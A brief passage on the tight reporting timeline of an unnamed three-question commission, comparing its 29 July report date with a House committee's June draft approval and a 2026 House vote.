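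The three-question commission would have little time to report in 2027. Its first report is due on 29 July, a week later in the year than the House vote in 2026. To reach the House committee before it approved its draft in early June, the commissioners would have to report by about mid-May, two weeks after their first meeting.
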